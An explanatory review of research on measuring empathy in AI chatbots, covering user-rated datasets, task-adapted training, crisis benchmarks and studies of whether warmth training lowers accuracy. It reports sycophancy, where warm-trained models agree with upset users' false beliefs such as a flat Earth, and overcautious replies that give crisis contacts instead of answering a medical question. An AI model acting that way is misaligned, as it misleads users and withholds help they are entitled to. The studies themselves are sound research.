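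These choices were between AI and a stranger. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron suggests that people might accept less skilful empathy from someone who knows them well. Wenger adds that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available, a situation the experiments did not include. Cameron also says that people who used AI more often were not more willing to choose it for empathy.

Blinded ratings can still be useful for comparing two assistants, since users know that both are machines and any penalty for that should affect both. They are a poor guide to how an assistant compares with a doctor or a friend, because they leave out what it means to the recipient that a particular person replied, and whether the recipient would have gone to a machine for empathy at all.

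## How much empathy do people want in everyday use?

In an early test of models outside the clinic, Lee and colleagues (2024) took 15 Reddit posts about parenting, relationships and work. A research assistant trained in psychology replied to each one, aiming to make the poster feel better, and GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral replied as "peer supporters". Without knowing the source of the replies, 193 people rated their empathy from 1 to 5. GPT-4 and Llama 2 scored 4.09, Mistral 3.70 and the human 3.41. In a second study, with 120 posts and no human replies, the models scored almost the same.

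This comparison is fairer than one with busy doctors on a forum because the human writer had time and instructions to be empathic, but one person wrote all the human replies. Newer models also follow a recognisable template. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found that replies from three model families alternate advice or information with paraphrases of the user's situation, and sometimes add validation, encouragement or an expression of emotion. Only 6.4% of the human replies in its second study fitted this template.

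Every post that Lee and colleagues used came from someone seeking support. They left out questions that a direct answer would settle, chose stories that needed a thoughtful response, and prompted the models to be empathic. The study therefore can't show how much empathy people want when they ask for something other than support.

In the study's one test of the amount of empathy, GPT-4 wrote extra replies at a "very high" and a "very low" level of empathic understanding. The high version scored 4.14, not significantly above the ordinary 4.09, so the ordinary replies may already have been close to the maximum. The low version scored 2.21, but it was dismissive rather than merely restrained. When a poster asked how to comfort a heartbroken colleague, GPT-4 replied that she would get over it. A considerate reply that went straight to the practical question would have been a better test of whether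 less empathy is sometimes enough.

### Users rate their own conversations

SENSE-7, the dataset that Suh and colleagues published in 2025, covers more of what people do with a general assistant. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company had 695 conversations about needs of their own. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four systems, all now old: GPT-4, GPT-4 with instructions to be more empathic, Llama 2, or GPT-3.5 with added notes about the user's intentions. Each conversation had four stages:

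1. The user picked one of nine topics and described the task. Four were information tasks, such as writing or learning a skill, three were personal issues, and two were problems at work. The user then marked the *desired empathy*, the amount they wanted, as minimal (1), moderate (2) or high (3).
2. They talked to the assistant for about 5 to 10 minutes.
3. They rated each of its replies for empathy overall and on seven dimensions, from "very poor" (1) to "very good" (5). They could also mark empathy as not applicable.
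4. They rated the whole conversation, including whether they had completed the task.

The seven dimensions describe behaviour that a user can observe.

| Dimension | What the user judges | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Affective understanding | Whether it recognises their feelings | Poor: a user overwhelmed by seven tips got an apology and three more |
| Cognitive understanding | Whether it grasps their goals and point of view | Poor: a user had to ask four more times for a detailed fitness plan |
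| Response appropriateness | Whether it adapts, including when to give advice | Good: it acknowledged a user's anxiety, then gave practical steps |
| Prosocial expression | Whether it shows concern and a wish to help | Poor: it told a user who was suing a sister that it couldn't help |
| Interest | Whether it shows curiosity and attention | Good: it asked for a list of priorities before summarising them |
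| Contextual understanding | Whether it considers their circumstances | Poor: it gave generic suggestions to a user with possible depression |
| Relational continuity | Whether it uses what they said earlier | Good: it remembered that a user sometimes cut short the dog's walk |

This is a much broader idea of empathy than EPITOME's. Asking for the list of priorities would score nothing under EPITOME, but it pleasantly surprised the user. Another participant first imagined that an empathic assistant would say things like "wow that sounds really hard, I am so sorry". She later wanted more empathy, but in a subtler form, with answers and formatting that suited what she had told the assistant.

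With other factors held constant, people wanted more empathy for a personal issue (0.68 points more on the three-point scale) or a problem at work (0.41 points more) than for an information task. Most of the older age groups wanted more empathy than participants under 26 did. The topic made less difference to people who habitually manage their emotions by rethinking a situation.

Users marked empathy as applicable to only 45.9% of the 6,997 turns they labelled. A test that averages empathy scores across all replies would count many replies in the other turns as failures, even though users judged that empathy didn't apply there.

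These percentages don't describe all use of assistants. The participants worked in technology and mostly liked AI, and Suh and colleagues encouraged them to try a variety of topics. Suh and colleagues also showed them definitions of the seven dimensions before every conversation, which may have made them think about empathy more than they normally would. Without those definitions, people might well find empathy relevant in a smaller share of replies.

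### One poor reply, and the limits of prediction

When a user rated at least one reply poor on some dimension, the conversation's overall empathy score was about 0.66 points lower on the five-point scale. Users aged 26 to 55 were also less willing to use the assistant again for the same task, by 0.86 to 0.97 points. The poor reply may not have caused all of the difference. These conversations were longer (11.7 turns on average, against 9.5), and some may have run longer because they were already going badly. Still, averaging ratings across replies could hide a failure that mattered a great deal to the user.

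Longer replies did not get higher empathy ratings, unlike in some of the medical comparisons. GPT-4 with the empathy instructions scored highest, by 0.35 to 0.47 points. Since 44% of the conversations in the study were information tasks, this is some evidence against the worry that models show too much empathy. But the instructions covered all seven dimensions, including when to give advice, so they called for better judgement as well as more warmth.

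Suh and colleagues then tested whether a model could predict the users' ratings. GPT-4o read each of 672 conversations, along with the definitions and a few similar rated examples, and estimated how empathetic the user had found it. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.369 with the users' ratings. It chose the correct level out of five 48.7% of the time, compared with 47% for always choosing "very good". Its estimate was within one level of the user's rating 96% of the time, but always choosing "good" would have achieved 97%, because 652 of the 672 ratings were neutral, good or very good.

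Some of the difficulty comes from expectations that users never mentioned. One user marked replies down for not including videos, but had not asked for any. Another began with "simple steps to adopt", meaning leadership skills, and the assistant thought they wanted to adopt a child. No judge, human or machine, could have known from the transcript alone what these users wanted at the start, but the assistant could have found out by asking a clarifying question.

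The seven dimensions also added less detail than the table suggests. Users' ratings across the dimensions were so closely correlated (internal consistency of 0.96 out of a maximum of 1) that they may mostly reflect one general impression. Only 8.4% of the replies rated on all seven dimensions were rated good on one and poor on another.

### Training a model to fit the task

In *From Measurement to Expertise*, Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue that much earlier work stayed within narrow domains. They used the same 672 conversations to train models that adjust their empathy to the task. Across the eight tasks they analysed, people wanted much more empathy for personal issues and distressing situations than for learning a skill or thinking through a work assignment.

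Perceived empathy correlated at 0.64 with satisfaction, but this doesn't show that adding warmth everywhere would make users more satisfied. The same person gave both ratings just after the conversation, and a good answer could have raised both. Users also rated the quality of the empathy rather than its amount, so a brief reply that suited a practical request could score highly.

The researchers sorted the eight tasks into four groups with similar needs: distressing, social and personal situations; learning skills; work issues and careers; and work assignments and writing. They then trained a separate *adapter* for each group. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original model stays fixed. The training had four steps:

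1. GPT-4o invented opening messages for each group, based on the real ones. Llama 3 8B, a small model, then wrote both sides of the conversations that followed.
2. Two of the researchers decided what kind of empathy suited each group and turned this into instructions.
3. GPT-4o rewrote the assistant's replies in both the real and invented conversations. One version followed the instructions, and another was deliberately unempathetic.
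4. Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, which is smaller still, learned from the empathetic versions.

The average gap between desired and measured empathy fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Adapters also kept their style better over long conversations than written instructions, whose effect faded as the text grew.

The meaning of the 0.12 depends on the scoring. The initial gap seems to be based on participants' own ratings, but no user rated the adapted models. A program trained on the earlier ratings estimated how users would have rated them. Its estimates correlated with real ratings at 0.43, accounting for about 18% of the variation. The adapters may have learned to raise this program's scores more than they would raise people's ratings.

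Subtracting one rating from the other is also misleading, because the scales measure different things. Desired empathy is an *amount*, from minimal to high, while the users rated its *quality*, from very poor to very good. Suppose someone wants a spreadsheet formula, asks for minimal empathy, gets it and rates it "very good". The ratings would be at opposite ends of their scales, so subtracting them would show a large gap although nothing had gone wrong.

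Shayegani and colleagues also used separate scorers for each group of tasks. They trained these to put three versions of the same conversation in a fixed order:

$$s_{\text{empathetic}} > s_{\text{original}} > s_{\text{unempathetic}}$$

The adapters scored much higher than the original models. Llama 3's score for learning skills, for example, rose from 0.41 to 0.79 out of 1. But the ordering treats every rewritten version as an improvement, so these scorers had no examples of a reply with too much empathy.

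The instructions seem likely to produce such replies. Users wanted much less empathy when learning a skill, but the instructions for that group called for a high level of it, telling the model to be "super encouraging", to make users proud of themselves and to tell them how intelligent they were. The instructions for distressing situations said it was fine to show more empathy rather than less. The two sets of instructions called for different kinds of empathy, but neither called for restraint.

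In one of the paper's examples, a user who has been discussing a cancer diagnosis asks how checkpoint inhibitors, a type of immunotherapy, work. The adapted model explains them, but also praises the user for learning about treatment, says they are doing "an amazing job", and promises to support them at every step. Shayegani and colleagues present this as successfully maintained empathy. Some patients would welcome it, but others, having already received sympathy, might find it tiring to read through the praise to reach the explanation.

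The researchers acknowledge that they need human evaluation to find out whether users are more satisfied when a model's empathy is closer to what people want. They also tested only small models. The experiment shows that training can give a model different styles for different tasks, but not that users prefer the result.

### Too much empathy, or too little

In 2025, researchers in South Korea tested whether models overdo empathy. They used a discourse-completion task, a method from linguistics in which people read a short scenario and choose what to say next. The 12 scenarios varied in the speakers' relationship and in whether the news was good or bad. The options were three versions of a human reply (averaging about 9, 14 and 25 words), an AI-written reply of about 43 words, and a space for another answer. Forty Korean speakers took the test, and each model took it 40 times.

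People tended to choose longer replies for conversations between parents and children and shorter ones for conversations between friends, especially close friends. Most models chose the long AI-written reply more often than people did. In one example, an acquaintance complains that six months of English classes have been useless. The shortest reply sympathises in a sentence and suggests keeping at it, while the AI-written one also analyses the school's teaching method and proposes daily exercises. Larger models and those with extra training in Korean did not consistently match people's choices better.

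The test can't fully separate excessive empathy from excessive length. The AI-written option was always the longest of the prepared replies and the last on the list, so models may have selected it because of its length, position or familiar style. But the participants' comments support the researchers' interpretation. When asked why AI replies feel awkward, they mentioned overreaction and replies that felt like a burden.

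Models can also show too little empathy. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) rated conversations about health and found few empathetic expressions, some of them at the wrong moments. One model listed alarming possible diagnoses without acknowledging how they might affect the user. It had earlier called the symptoms "likely to be short-lived" and then "a cause for concern", without explaining the change. Making all models warmer, or all of them cooler, would therefore improve some conversations and worsen others.

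### Predicting which questions call for empathy

A model could avoid both mistakes more often if it first decided whether a message calls for empathy. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (Randhawa, Raza and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for this decision. It uses two of EPITOME's three categories: emotional reactions (expressing warmth or concern) and interpretations (expressing understanding). An annotator reads the patient's question before anyone has answered it and marks whether each kind of empathy is applicable.

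The framework lists cues for each decision. Strong negative emotion, serious symptoms and worry about a relative call for an emotional reaction. Distressing uncertainty, or symptoms that disrupt someone's emotional life, call for an interpretation. Routine health management, neutral descriptions of symptoms and purely factual questions call for neither. In an invented example, "Can I take ibuprofen with my hay fever tablets?" needs only a factual answer. If the writer adds that she has barely slept for a week because she is terrified of a bad reaction, the message calls for both an emotional reaction and an interpretation.

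Randhawa and colleagues had two annotators from Pakistan label 1,296 real questions from medical websites. They chose people without medical training because patients, not doctors, receive the replies. The annotators agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 for emotional reactions and 0.40 for interpretations. On the test questions where they agreed, they judged each kind of empathy applicable only about half the time.

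A small language model trained on the annotators' labels predicted them well. Its F1, averaged over the labels "applicable" and "not applicable", was 0.92 for emotional reactions and 0.87 for interpretations. Marking every question as applicable would have scored about 0.35. But the training and test data included only questions where the annotators agreed. The annotators disagreed about emotional reactions for 24% of the questions and about interpretations for 31%, and those are presumably the hardest cases for a real assistant too.

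GPT-4o labelled the same questions using the framework, and it sometimes saw a need for empathy where the annotators had not. It marked 100 questions as calling for an emotional reaction because of serious symptoms when neither person had. One of the researchers reviewed 25 of these:

- In 40%, GPT-4o was right, and the annotators had missed a chronic or life-threatening condition, such as complications after a liver transplant.
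- In 16%, either answer was reasonable.
- In 44%, GPT-4o had treated a vivid but minor symptom as serious, such as a numb lip after dental problems.

GPT-4o was less reliable about hardship and the emotional impact of symptoms. In 75–80% of the disagreements reviewed in these areas, it mistook physical discomfort for emotional distress. Randhawa and colleagues suggest that mostly Western training data may have contributed to this. Because the study used two annotators from one country, its results can't distinguish a cultural difference from the annotators' individual views.

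The framework covers only whether empathy applies, not how much to show, and the people who wrote the questions did not check the labels. It is still a useful addition to the usual tests because it counts a plain answer to a plain question as correct. In the Mayo Clinic study of prostate patients, for instance, the man who only wanted to confirm the date of his blood test would probably have been in the group that needed no empathy.

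### Scoring for a fitting level

*Appropriateness of Empathy in AI* (2026) argues for judging whether a reply's empathy is appropriate, not how much there is. It treats empathy as a signal with a cost, which the chatbot should match to the emotional demand in the user's message. Exaggerated empathy can seem artificial or manipulative, while too little can seem cold.

An invented test with three requests shows how much this changes a ranking. One user wants a formula fixed and desires minimal empathy (1). Another wants help with a cover letter after losing a job and desires a moderate amount (2). A third is working out how to tell the children about a divorce and desires a high level (3). Suppose raters measure the amount of empathy in each reply on the same scale. If $d_i$ is the amount the user wants for request $i$ and $e_i$ is the amount in the reply, then the average misfit over $n$ requests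 is

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |e_i - d_i|$$

| Model | Formula | Cover letter | Divorce | Average empathy | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warm | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Adapts to the request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Always plain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A scale that treats more empathy as better ranks the always-warm model first. Scoring by how far a response's empathy is from what the user wanted ranks the adaptive model first and ties the other two, even though one shows too much empathy and the other too little. A useful test would therefore also report which of these errors a model makes. It might also weight them differently, since an unnecessary kind sentence above a formula is usually a smaller fault than a brisk checklist for someone whose marriage has just ended.

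The kind of empathy matters as well as the amount. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American chatbot users about what empathy meant to them. Their answers included listening without offering direct solutions, but also giving practical advice and challenging a user's opinion when appropriate. Two people who both want "high" empathy could therefore want opposite replies. The participants asked for more control over when and how chatbots express empathy, partly because feeling understood had led them to disclose more sensitive information than they otherwise would have.

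A setting chosen in advance would help, but people's needs can change during a conversation. The woman with the spreadsheet problem may want only a formula at first and then decide to talk about her boss. Researchers could track such changes by asking users after each reply whether it contained too little empathy, too much or about the right amount. Users can't report too much empathy on the usual scale from "not empathic" to "very empathic".

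## Can a high empathy score hide a bad answer?

It can, because most empathy tests don't check whether a reply is true or safe. Suppose a woman writes that she stopped taking her antidepressants last week, now feels dizzy, and thinks the pills must have been poisoning her. A model replies, "I'm so sorry. It must be terrifying to think your own medicine was poisoning you. Are you feeling angry with your doctor?"

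This reply could score 6 out of 6 under EPITOME, the coding scheme from peer support. But it doesn't correct her false belief, and it doesn't mention that stopping antidepressants suddenly often causes dizziness or that she should call her doctor.

The problem gets worse if making a model warmer also makes it less accurate, as two studies from 2026 dispute.

### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this in three steps:

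1. They collected 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to be warmer without changing its meaning or facts.
2. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations. The models, all now old, ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o.
3. They put 1,625 questions to each model before and after this training. The questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marks.

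The warm models made more errors than the original models on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia, with an overall average of 7.4. These increases were large, given that the original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which probably describes particular models under the worst conditions, since no set of questions had an average increase that large.

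Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal remarks or mistaken guesses to the same questions, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
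| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. This is sycophancy, but it explains only part of the 11-point increase in errors when users state false beliefs. The warm models already made about 7 points more errors than the originals when the user stated no belief, so the false belief added roughly 4 points.

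Several checks make other explanations for the increase in errors less likely. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

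In the most important check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, but with cold replies that were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Training on these conversations therefore didn't harm accuracy in itself, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. Instructing models to be warm, instead of training them to be, also caused errors, but fewer and less consistently.

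### Was it the warmth or the training data?

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the training conversations caused much of the decline. The conversations were often long and varied, while the tests were mostly single questions. Training on one kind of text can make a model worse at another, whatever the tone.

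To test this, they built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models on three versions of it. The first kept the original replies, and the second made every reply warm. The third matched the tone to the request: direct for facts, firm for mistaken claims, professional for medicine and other serious matters, and warm for emotional support. The table gives averages for the three models, calculated from the published results.

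| Test | Before training | Original replies | All warm | Matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (% correct) | 68 | 55 | 60 | 62 |
| Misconceptions (% correct) | 76 | 69 | 71 | 71 |
| Trivia (% correct) | 56 | 49 | 50 | 48 |
| Medicine (% correct) | 64 | 59 | 59 | 60 |
| Honesty under pressure (%) | 50 | 46 | 55 | 70 |
| Empathy in counselling (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Without this control, researchers could easily blame warmth for losses that would have happened anyway. Matching the tone to the request made the models more honest but lowered their empathy scores in counselling.

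Shi and colleagues then trained the models on 4,803 examples closer to the test tasks. This time, all-warm training did not change Llama-3.1-8B's scores for trivia, medicine and misconceptions, and they conclude that mismatched data had caused most of the earlier losses. However, several examples came from the training portions of the same benchmarks, so it is less surprising that the scores did not fall.

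One result from this experiment supports Ibrahim and colleagues. The honesty test pressures models to say false things, for example by requesting an article that "proves" the moon landing was a hoax. After all-warm training, average honesty fell from 50% to 35%, with a drop in all three models. After matched-tone training, it was 52%. Reducing the mismatch in the data evidently didn't remove every downside of being warm all the time.

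The other experiments had mixed results. Telling GPT-4o-mini to talk like the user's closest friend lowered its trivia score from 73% to 62%, but telling it to be warm only on emotional topics did not lower the score. The friendly prompt halved Llama's medical reasoning score but raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the prompt's detailed instructions helped the model organise its work. Rewarding another model mainly for empathy raised its counselling score from 3.6 to 3.9 and lowered its trivia and honesty scores by about 6 points each.

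Shi and colleagues also added emotional remarks to 1,664 questions, creating eight versions of each. With these remarks, honesty rose in all six models tested, but medical reasoning fell in five. The original Llama sometimes responded to an emotional medical question with crisis-support contacts instead of an answer. Such a reply might seem caring and cautious, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted to know what was causing a rash.

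### What would settle the dispute

The two studies agree on more than the reply's title suggests. Both find that warmth can reduce accuracy on some tasks, and that the effect of a warm prompt varies between models. Neither rules out a model that is both warm and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, while Shi and colleagues recommend matching the tone to the request.

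Ibrahim and colleagues disagree with Shi and colleagues about what caused the errors, and each study lacks the other's best control. Ibrahim and colleagues did not train on the original replies, and Shi and colleagues did not train on cold ones. Shi and colleagues also don't discuss the cold models, although these were already in the version they were answering of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). If the conversations alone had caused the errors, cold training should have caused them too.

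Shi and colleagues' training may also have been more disruptive, since it used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues' did. Llama-3.1-8B lost 14 points in mathematics after Shi and colleagues trained it on the original replies, but kept its score after Ibrahim and colleagues' warm training. Training the same models on original, warm and cold replies with identical settings would be a better experiment.

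The two studies' tests of sycophancy aren't comparable either. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether models agreed with users' factual mistakes, whereas Shi and colleagues' main test used opinions about philosophy, politics and language research. Agreeing with a user's politics may be a fault, but it isn't a factual error. For now, the evidence supports only the claim that training a model to be warm in every reply can make it less accurate, by an amount that depends on the model and how it was trained.

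### Surface warmth and substantive empathy

Shi and colleagues also question how Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues used SocioT Warmth, a tool that uses an old language model to compare how likely a reply is after phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". In a small check, "Just OK." scored 0.187, higher than the 0.091 for a reply that expressed sympathy and offered to listen.

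This supports a distinction between *surface warmth*, which is friendly wording, and *substantive empathy*, which acknowledges what the particular person feels and why. Human raters also found Ibrahim and colleagues' trained models warmer, so the tool's faults don't overturn their result. But the result is about warmth, and it may not apply to a model that shows understanding without flattering or reassuring everyone. The paper's title used "warm and empathetic" in 2025 but only "warm" in 2026.

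Shi and colleagues built the Empathy Preference Benchmark to test whether automated judges can recognise substantive empathy. It has about 1,000 cases, some about everyday troubles and others with a correct answer. For each case, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic and an unempathetic reply of similar length and content, and a smaller model wrote a short, neutral reply.

In one case, a user has taken up gardening to cope with a hard time. They have planted 90 geraniums and 40 fewer petunias, and ask for the total. Both longer replies give 140. The empathetic one adds that gardening can be comforting, while the other only explains the arithmetic.

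People rated the replies for empathy from 1 to 5, and no one rated two versions of the same case. The table shows how often each automated judge ranked a pair in the same order as the human ratings.

| Judge | Replies with similar length and content | Empathetic reply against short, neutral reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 98.7% |
| Classifier trained by Shi and colleagues | 60.7% | 90.7% |
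| SocioT Warmth | 50.7% | 11.7% |

The judges did well when one reply was much shorter and had no emotional content, but were much less reliable when the difference was subtle. This fits LLM judges' tendency to prefer generic warmth in close cases. The scoring rule also counted near-ties as disagreements, which lowered all the figures somewhat.

The benchmark is designed to keep the facts similar, so it can't test whether a judge would reward a warm but wrong reply. The prompt for GPT-4o and Gemini includes the instruction, "Do not confuse empathy with correctness, safety, or detail." That is sensible for measuring empathy, but a judge that follows it could give full marks to the reply about the antidepressants.

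### Recognising a crisis but missing a step

Accuracy isn't enough when someone is in danger, because a reply can be kind and contain no errors but leave out the most important help. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. They also edited and expanded a model's draft criteria for each conversation, and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20. Three LLM judges decided by majority whether the model's final reply met each criterion. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

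$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i \ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In an invented example, a reply can earn 12 points for recognising suicidal thoughts, 8 for showing compassion, 10 for suggesting a way to get through the next hour and 20 for giving the number of a crisis line. A warm reply that does only the first two earns 20 of the 50 points, or 40%.

The best model scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. The clinicians' own example replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the criteria when they wrote them. The next table shows the share of weighted criteria that models met in six of the seven areas.

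| Area | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Directing the user to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Steps to reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |

The seventh area was telling users that the model isn't a clinician, which most models rarely did. Several models met over 85% of the compassion criteria, and so would have scored highly on an empathy test, but they met under half of the criteria for reducing distress.

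Models still missed at least one of the specified steps towards outside help in 35.3% of the conversations where they met every criterion for recognising the crisis. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. If the sample is typical, models offered no route in about 2% of all the conversations where they had fully recognised the crisis. The usual fault was incomplete or generic guidance.

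The score is biased towards longer replies, because they have more chances to meet the criteria. The top model's replies had a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and a rough adjustment for length moved it from first to seventh. A frightened person may not read a reply that long. Rein and colleagues also found only weak evidence that the total score matches clinicians' overall judgement of a reply.

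Results also depend on how obvious the crisis is. In more than 50,000 simulated conversations, Transluce found that newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with requests for stories or role-play about suicide.

In June 2026, researchers released a broader safety test for emotional-support chatbots, designed for Mexican Spanish and US English. The published results cover only the Spanish version. One model plays people seeking help, using 140 starting instructions and 34 characters. Another model scores each whole conversation on 19 measures, including crisis handling, emotional safety and cultural adaptation.

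Three leading models had overall scores within 0.74 points of one another but differed by up to six points on individual measures. Scores also changed when the researchers repeated the same test, and even the steadiest model's scores on one crisis measure ranged from 2 to 10. A single good result on such a measure is weak evidence that the next user in crisis will get a good reply.

### Which scores to report with empathy

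Any test that includes factual questions should score the *same* replies for empathy and accuracy. Separate averages aren't enough. If a share $e$ of the replies are empathetic and a share $c$ are correct, the share $b$ that are both can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\; e + c - 1) \le b \le \min(e, c)$$

If 80% of replies are empathetic and 80% are correct, the share that are both, $b$, could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. At 60%, every wrong answer would also be empathetic. Averaging the two scores would be worse, because a reply with 5 for empathy and 1 for accuracy would have the same average as a reply with 3 for both.

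Researchers should also repeat each factual question with a sad remark, a false belief, or both added, and report the change in accuracy. This would show whether a model gives worse information to people who are upset or mistaken. When a model edits a doctor's reply, researchers need to check that it hasn't dropped or changed any medical facts.

Evaluations of conversations that may involve danger need a safety score separate from the empathy score, covering both what the model did to help and what it avoided saying. The worst result over several runs also matters in these conversations. An evaluation of answers to a spreadsheet question can omit the safety score but still needs to check that the formula works.

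## Do results from one domain hold in others?

Some results hold across domains. People have rated models' replies as more empathetic than human replies on medical websites, in support chats and in response to everyday troubles. It is much less clear whether a model that outperforms other models in one setting will also do so in another. There is also very little evidence about practical requests, even though they make up most of what people ask general assistants.

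### The charge of narrowness

Shayegani and colleagues list studies of healthcare, psychotherapy, doctor–patient conversations, counselling, group identity and emotional intelligence, and argue that such narrow work applies less well to the varied needs people have elsewhere. Lee and colleagues raised a similar concern a year earlier. Of the three previous studies in their comparison, two were medical and the third used posts from a mental health forum. They added that empathy often isn't the main goal of such conversations.

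Sorin, Brin and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models and Empathy*, reviewed studies published between December 2022 and February 2024 that evaluated empathy in models' output. They found 12, all from 2023, of which seven were medical. One medical study had ChatGPT help a doctor rehearse breaking bad news, another had it support people with liver disease, and a third used medical exam questions on communication and ethics. The other five dealt mainly with emotional conversations or awareness of emotions. None of the 12 gave a model an ordinary practical request, such as help with a spreadsheet.

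The review covers an early period. Every study in it tested GPT-3.5, and the one about bad news consisted of a single example. Two of the five databases that Sorin and colleagues searched were medical, which may have raised the share of medical studies. They also make one result sound broader than it was by writing that *patients* preferred ChatGPT's answers in the 2023 Reddit study, when the raters were clinicians.

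This evidence shows that early tests covered few domains. Shayegani and colleagues did not test whether the results of those tests carry over to other domains, for example whether a model that comforts patients well gives worse help with cover letters. They compared their adapters with ordinary models on conversations from one dataset and on others modelled on it. Their list also mixes topics, such as healthcare, with types of test, such as emotional intelligence tests, which can cover any topic.

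### Several ways to be narrow

A test can cover many topics and still be narrow in other ways. EmotionQueen and EmotionBench, for example, aren't confined to medicine or counselling, but EmotionBench provokes only negative emotions, and every statement in EmotionQueen calls for an empathetic reply. The table compares ten tests on these points.

| Test | Topics | Format | Emotions | Users | What counts as good |
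|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPITOME | Mental health | One reply to one post | Mostly distress | Forum members | More empathy |
| EmpatheticDialogues | Any emotional event | Replies in a short chat | 32, pleasant and unpleasant | American crowdworkers | More empathy |
| EmotionBench | Everyday misfortunes | Mood ratings | Eight, all negative | None; the model imagines the event | A reaction like the average person's |
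| EmotionQueen | Five areas of life | One reply to one statement | About 70% negative | Invented by GPT-4 | Responding to the feeling or need set by the task |
| GIEBench | Controversial questions | Multiple choice | None in particular | 97 identities | Agreeing with the group's presumed view |
| AEQ-Bench | Six topics | One reply to a recording | Varied | Recorded speakers | Adapting to context and tone |
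| HEART | Personal troubles | One reply to a longer chat | Mostly distress | Crowdworkers | Beating a rival reply |
| EMPA | Six areas of life | Whole conversation | Personal crises | Simulated, half of them guarded | Meeting needs written for the character |
| AttuneBench | 50 topics | Whole conversation | Any | 11 American adults | Matching each person's preferences |
| SENSE-7 | Writing, learning, work and personal problems | Whole conversation | Any or none | 109 technology employees | Each user's own rating |

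Only AttuneBench and SENSE-7 let users decide what counts as a good reply to them, and only SENSE-7 deliberately includes many tasks that may need little empathy.

Tests of "everyday" conversation can also be narrower than they sound. Wang and colleagues, who developed the training method PERM, tried it on 415 "daily conversations" that a company generated. In all of them, the user expresses an emotional need. In the published example, the owner of a decorating business says he has been feeling anxious and asks how to adjust his mindset. Similarly, *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes the Heart-to-Heart Talk benchmark under non-clinical evaluation, but the benchmark's 4,650 simulated conversations include therapy-style scenarios. The spoken benchmark AEQ-Bench is more varied, since Luo and colleagues classify 985 of its items as chatting and 900 as asking for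 help.

Language and culture also limit how far the results generalise. *HEART* uses mainly English conversations that follow Western norms of emotional support, and Lubrano and colleagues accepted only native English speakers living in the United States for AttuneBench. However, EmoBench has a Chinese version, and other researchers have tested models in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. But separate tests in different languages can't show whether a result carries over, because the topics, models and raters usually change too. To test that, researchers would need equivalent conversations in both languages, rated by native speakers of each.

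The kind of user may also matter. In AttuneBench, models were worse at estimating the emotions of participants who reported a mental health diagnosis. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit for naming a similar emotion, they averaged 0.202 for these participants and 0.310 for the others. The gap appeared in all 11 models. However, the comparison is between five people and six, so the habits of one or two individuals could explain the gap, and testing more models on the same people wouldn't rule that out.

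### What people use chatbots for

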